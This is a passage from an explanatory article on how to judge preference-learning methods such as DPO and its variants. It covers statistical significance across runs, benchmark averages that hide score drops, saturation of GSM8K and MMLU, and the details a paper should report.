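Benchmark scores could easily have hidden the effect of the one design choice that mattered, whether a method was pairwise or pointwise. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B on preference pairs about mathematics. The four pairwise methods averaged 31.5% to 32.8% on six mathematics tests, while the pointwise methods averaged 30.8% to 31.0%. But Cal-DPO, a pointwise method, had the highest GSM8K score of all eight methods, at 87.6%.

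Li's study also found few clear differences between methods. It compared 19 DPO variants with ordinary DPO on a 1.5B model, using five runs each and preference pairs built from GSM8K's training problems. After correction for the 19 comparisons, no variant did significantly better than DPO on GSM8K, and SimPO did significantly worse. But even ORPO's average gain of 4.1 points over DPO was not significant after correction, so the study could easily have missed smaller real gains. The variants also ran at their published default settings, and the seed problem affected many of the runs. In a separate comparison of fewer methods, SimPO was the worst preference method at 1.5B and the best at 7B, so a ranking from one model size may not hold at another.

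Older comparisons are harder to interpret. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks, but it kept β fixed, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out, and didn't repeat its runs, as Li points out.

### What an average hides

An average can rise while some of the scores in it fall. In the mathematics experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the average for Qwen 2.5 7B on six tests rose from 13.4% for the base model to 30.2% after SFT and DPO. GSM8K, which rose from 22.3% to 83.0%, accounts for 60% of that gain. On the 2024 AIME, a much harder test, the score fell from 2.9% to 1.1%. SFT caused the fall, and DPO recovered a little of it.

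The fall amounts to less than one problem out of the competition's 30, so it may not mean much. But the average gives those 30 problems the same weight as GSM8K's 1,319. Readers need the separate scores to see the fall and how little evidence there is for it.

Averages can also be flat because the training barely changes the score on any of the tests. In Li's experiments, models trained with five different methods spanned 19 points on GSM8K, the task they were trained for. Their averages over ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's. Someone with only those three tests would have concluded that the choice of method made no difference.

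### Tests with no room left

Strong models have little room to improve on the older tests. A version of Qwen3 14B in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) scored 97.1% on GSM8K. It missed about 38 problems, so a perfect score would be only 2.9 points higher. A saturated test is therefore more useful for detecting a large loss of ability than for showing improvement.

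Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near its ceiling and too close together to distinguish. They measure this with the index

$$S=e^{-R^2},$$

where $R$ is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated.

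That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt n$. Suppose the first and fifth models score 97% and 96% on GSM8K. Their method gives an index of 0.95, or very high saturation, but using all 1,319 questions gives 0.14, which is low. Switching to the full number of questions moved more than 80% of the benchmarks into a different category but barely changed their order, so the order is more trustworthy than the count.

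By late 2026, GSM8K and MMLU were of little use for ranking the strongest models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the method page of an independent testing company, lists even the harder MMLU-Pro as a legacy evaluation, along with MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME. Small models still have room to improve on GSM8K and MMLU. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 E2B scored 71.1% on MMLU and 80.9% on GSM8K, even when it could reason before answering. The invented 8B models are also far from the ceiling, so saturation can't explain why their MMLU scores barely differ.

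Win rates can hit a ceiling too. On a summarization task, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that seven of the eight methods beat the dataset's own summaries between 90% and 93% of the time. A stronger competitor or harder prompts might have revealed differences between them.

### What a paper has to report

A reader can judge a claim of better preference learning only if the paper gives:

- accuracy on held-out pairs, with the number of pairs and some estimate of how often raters disagree;
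- win rates against the model's own starting point, with the judge, the prompts and the average answer lengths;
- the KL divergence of each checkpoint and the rule for choosing checkpoints;
- the settings tried for every method, including the older ones;
- the number of training runs and the variation between them;
- separate benchmark scores for every model, including the reference model, with results for each question;
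- a shuffled-label run, if the paper credits the preferences with a benchmark gain.
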